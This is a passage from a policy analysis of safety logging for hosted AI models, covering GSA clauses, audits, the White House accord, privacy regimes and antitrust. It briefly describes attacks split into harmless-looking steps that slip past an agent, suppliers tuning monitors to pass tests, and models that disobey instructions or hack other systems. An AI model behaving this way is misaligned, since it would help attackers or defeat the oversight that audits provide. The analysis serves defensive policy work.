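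GSA's draft clause needs an exception for safety logging. The Business Software Alliance proposed an exception that would also cover product development, while CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC wanted the clause to allow routine safety work.

One new suggestion is a narrower exception that would not cover product development. It would let a supplier keep an agency's prompts and answers for up to 30 days, separately from other customers' data, and search them automatically for serious misuse. A person could read flagged content only with the agency's approval.

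The June draft has a companion clause for each of four roles, according to Crowell & Moring. GSA could put this exception in the clause for the "LLM System Operator", the company that hosts and runs the model. A developer that doesn't run the model could then receive classifier scores without receiving the agency's text.

GSA could go further and require misuse monitoring. The June draft already requires contractors to ensure that models are "developed and monitored" in line with its principles on unbiased AI. Before ending a contract over a breach of those principles, the agency must give the contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem. The same procedure would work for a supplier whose monitor fails a detection test.

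### Asking suppliers what they can detect

Questionnaires are the easiest rules to change, because any buyer can add a question tomorrow. The Cloud Security Alliance could also add these questions, all new suggestions, to its AI questionnaire:

1. Can you detect misuse spread across several requests, accounts or customers?
2. What share of your traffic does this monitoring cover, and which customers are exempt?
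3. When did you last test it with simulated attacks, and what share did it catch?
4. Who receives an alert, and how soon must they act on it?

Asking is in a bank's own interest, because the bank would learn from the answers whether anyone is likely to notice a thief using its account.

Suppliers answer questionnaires themselves, so a bank would also want evidence that the answers are true. A supplier could promise its customers that it tests its misuse detection every month, and its SOC 2 auditor could then check that it does. The AICPA, which owns the SOC 2 criteria, could encourage this by adding misuse detection to its "points of focus", the examples that help auditors apply each criterion. It could do so without changing the criteria, as it did when it revised the examples in 2022. A supplier could still ignore the new example, because the points of focus aren't mandatory.

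The accounting profession is already moving towards technical testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certification for AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly tests of the agents. A buyer should check whether those tests include attacks spread over time, since an agent can refuse every request that is harmful on its own and still help with an attack split into steps that look harmless.

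### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord in which leading AI companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the dates the companies have since agreed to. By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX should each form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The agreed dates do not include one for finishing an audit.

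The promises are voluntary. President Trump called them "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open.

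One of those questions is whether the audits will cover customers' misuse at all. The passages that Duball quotes concern controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models and to prevent them from hacking other systems. A company could meet these requirements by monitoring for models that disobey instructions, without checking whether customers are using the models to commit crimes.

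The accord also doesn't specify who may be an auditor. It doesn't define the necessary qualifications, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai, who points out these omissions, runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would benefit from formal standards.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes stricter conditions. Evaluators would keep full editorial control, disclose their methods and the access they received, and have no other significant business with the company. The last condition might exclude an accounting firm that already sells the developer its SOC 2 report, even though that firm would know the developer's controls well.

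Auditors who read customers' conversations might need their own BAAs under HIPAA, and GSA's June draft might not allow them to see an agency's prompts at all. They could avoid most of these problems by running simulated attacks from test accounts and checking the records of who opened real conversations, since neither requires reading any customer's text.

The audits may also miss monitoring done by another company. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six signatories, but AWS stores and reviews the logs for Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock. An audit limited to Anthropic's systems would provide little evidence of whether AWS notices an attack there.

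The companies can still fill some of these gaps in the standards due on 31 January. A new suggestion is that each company report three figures to its auditor and its board committee: the share of traffic it monitors across requests, the share of simulated campaigns it catches, and the number of times its staff opened customer content. The first figure would show how much traffic escapes this monitoring because customers have opted out.

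### A sample log under four regimes

A specific log makes it easier to see where the rules conflict. Suppose a host that runs a frontier model for hospitals, agencies and banks keeps the following for every request:

| Item | Example | Deleted after |
|---|---|---|
| Account number | A random code, with the customer's real identity stored separately | 12 months |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 10:14 | 12 months |
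| Classifier category | Cyberattack | 12 months |
| Classifier score | 0.81 out of 1 | 12 months |
| Content | The prompt and answer, encrypted | 30 days |
| Access record | Who opened the content, when and why | 12 months |

The 30-day period comes from Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the help page for its June 2026 rule. The 12-month period matches the federal logging memo's minimum for retrievable logs. The host holds the encryption keys and can search everything with software, but its staff can open only flagged content.

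| Part of the log | HIPAA | FedRAMP | GSA's June draft | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account numbers, times and scores | Passes | Passes | Unclear, and fails once the contract ends | Probably passes |
| 30 days of encrypted content | Passes if the BAA permits it | Passes if the assessment covers the storage | Fails without an exception | Probably passes for ordinary business data; fails for health data without further legal grounds |
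| Staff reading flagged content | Passes if the BAA permits it | Passes if the assessment covers the staff | Fails without an exception | Probably passes |
| Comparing content between customers | Unclear | Passes inside the boundary | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access record | Passes | Passes | Passes if it contains no government data | Passes |

Under HIPAA, whether scores count as patient data depends on who uses the model. If doctors use it, an account number and a score normally don't identify a patient. But if the hospital offers patients a chatbot and the host gives each patient a code, the code and the exact time could both count as identifiers. If they did, the host would have to protect the scores as patient data. The host would also need to delete the content early if the hospital ended its contract on day 10, unless deletion was infeasible.

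FedRAMP is the easiest of the four to satisfy, but a host that previously stored nothing should allow about six weeks to notify agencies before it starts the log.

GSA's clause is the hardest to satisfy because the log's retention periods could be too long in some cases and too short in others. The host would have to delete the agency's scores when the contract ended, even if they were only a month old. But after a security incident involving government data, it would have to preserve relevant logs for at least 90 days, so deleting the content after 30 days could breach the contract. The host needs a way to suspend deletion for one incident without keeping everyone else's prompts.

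Replacing names with random codes helps show that the host has limited the risk, but the log still falls under the GDPR because the host can look up who is behind each code. Another new suggestion is that an industry association could draft a code of conduct for such logs and ask a privacy regulator to approve it. Article 40 of the GDPR allows codes of conduct to cover companies' legitimate interests and the use of pseudonyms. A code of conduct could settle the 30-day period for ordinary business data, but it couldn't create an exception for health data.

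Customer-held keys would remove much of the difficulty with human review under GSA's clause. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing or Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), both described under "Monitoring data that the customer holds", the supplier's staff normally can't read the content. The clause might still forbid the automated search, because the supplier's software would be using government data for a purpose that the contract doesn't mention.

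### Should logging be compulsory?

Most of these changes would only allow logging. The case for requiring it depends on five premises:

1. Some serious misuse is visible only across several requests.
2. Finding it requires a stored record.
3. The record prevents more harm than it causes.
4. Developers acting alone will monitor too little.
5. Developers can't safely solve this by agreeing among themselves.

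The campaigns that Anthropic has disrupted support the first premise well. But the benefit of extending logging to accounts with zero data retention (ZDR) is uncertain, because nobody has published how often such attacks come through those accounts.

The second premise is true only if "record" includes scores and other derived data. A rule requiring every developer to store full text would go beyond the evidence and prevent developers from finding less intrusive methods, like those OpenAI and Anthropic found within three months of the June rule.

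### The harm a log can do

Privacy objections mostly concern the third premise. The longer data is kept, the more a thief can steal, though Dragos' canary study found that even a strict retention setting can't protect prompts in transit.

Courts can also demand stored prompts, as The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI showed. Congress could protect safety logs from use in unrelated lawsuits, much as the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally keeps hospitals' confidential reports to patient safety organisations out of court. Protecting AI logs this way is a new suggestion and is unlikely to become law soon. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse over AI legislation, which Trump opposes.

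Safety logging also monitors people who have done nothing wrong, such as security testers, virologists and criminal lawyers, whose questions may look dangerous. A requirement should therefore cover only a short, published list of severe harms, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and not a developer's other usage policies. It should also let customers explain flagged activity before they lose access, except in an emergency.

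A government that requires monitoring may also want to see the results. The case for safety logging does not depend on giving officials direct access to a developer's logs. A law ordering developers to search every prompt could weaken prosecutions, as a duty to scan for child abuse images might. An agency that requires monitoring only of its own account would mostly avoid this problem.

The third premise is plausible for most business data if the log covers narrow categories, is kept for a short time, and is encrypted with keys the customer holds. It is much weaker if the developer's staff can read the log freely, or if nobody searches it, because keeping an unsearched log reduces privacy just as much but provides almost none of the benefit.

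### Losing customers to rivals

The fourth premise is about competition. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from customers who want ZDR. If it alone required logs, it would lose 20% of that revenue to rivals. If every developer required them, it would lose only 2%, because few customers would give up frontier models. Suppose also that catching more attackers is worth $10 million a year to the developer, through fewer lawsuits and a better reputation.

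Acting alone, the developer would lose $20 million to gain $10 million, so it wouldn't require logs. Under a common rule, it would lose only $2 million and would come out ahead. More generally, with R for the revenue at stake, b for the developer's own benefit, s for the share lost when it acts alone and e for the share lost when everyone acts, a common rule changes its decision when

e × R < b < s × R.

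The developer's benefit also understates the benefit to society, because many of the people whom early detection protects pay the developer nothing.

The real values of s and e are unknown, since Anthropic hasn't published how many customers it lost because of its June rule. But it relaxed the rule soon after OpenAI previewed an alternative, which fits the premise.

The same events are also evidence against the premise, because both companies competed by making cross-request monitoring more private instead of abandoning it. Competition may therefore produce adequate monitoring for large companies even if no rule requires it, but it gives developers little reason to publish how well the monitoring works.

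### Why developers can't simply agree

A developer may independently decide to copy a rival's retention policy, but developers that agree to adopt the same policy risk breaking US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including agreements about terms other than price. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled against dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to patients' insurers. Developers that jointly refused to offer zero data retention (ZDR) would likewise be withholding something their customers want.

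Safety would be an uncertain defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself could be dangerous. Developers would have a stronger defence if they agreed only on how to measure detection, because they could still compete on price, storage and privacy.

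The White House's involvement doesn't protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme gave the oil companies no immunity. The accord's signatories should therefore be careful in January. Each can write its own minimum standards, but a shared promise to stop selling zero data retention (ZDR) would invite a lawsuit.

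Developers have lawful ways to cooperate. They can jointly ask the government for a common rule, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). They can also exchange technical details of attacks. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

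A private standard is riskier if the developers control it. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code, and the Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity. If the Cloud Security Alliance or the AICPA wrote a detection standard, buyers and independent experts should have enough votes to overrule the developers.

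The fifth premise therefore holds for an agreement to refuse zero data retention (ZDR), but not for all cooperation. A common rule on retention would have to come from somebody with authority over all the competitors, such as a legislature or regulator, or from a buyer as large as the federal government. States could act before Congress does. According to Crowell & Moring, New York's attorney general announced a unit on 17 November to enforce the state's RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Requiring logging would probably take new legislation, however.

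### What a requirement should demand

The evidence best supports requiring developers and hosts to show that they can detect serious misuse across requests. They could choose to use scores, their own logs or logs held by the customer. This requirement would fit more existing regimes than a rule that full text be kept for 30 days, which GSA's draft clause would forbid and European hospitals might be unable to accept.

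A supplier could comply with any such rule on paper without improving safety. If the rule required only a log, the supplier could store prompts and never examine them. Requiring suppliers to detect simulated attacks would make this harder, but a supplier could tune its monitor to the tests. The auditor would need to change the attacks regularly and keep the next set secret.

Small suppliers would struggle with the fixed costs of building a monitor and paying for an audit. Desai warns that assessments could become too expensive for smaller firms. Reviewing alerts would be a smaller problem. In the earlier hypothetical, the alarm listed nearly 90 of about 10,000 accounts, which would take about 45 hours to review at half an hour each. A supplier with 100 accounts would usually have one alert or none. The duty should therefore fall mainly on the company that runs the frontier model, and resellers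 should answer questions about their own customers.

The hardest objection to answer is that strict rules could push people towards running open-weight models privately, where no developer or host can monitor them. In the example with $100 million of revenue, this would raise e, the share of customers who leave even when every developer follows the rule. Attackers have the strongest reason to leave, and a law firm that distrusts all outside storage might leave too. A logging requirement would then protect the public mainly against attacks that need a better model than the attacker can run privately.

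A safety logging rule that covered hosting companies would reach many users of open-weight models, because running a large model takes expensive hardware and many people rent access from a host instead. Together AI and similar hosts could monitor that traffic the way AWS monitors Claude. If the rule covered only the companies that develop frontier models, an attacker could avoid it without buying hardware by switching to one of these hosts.
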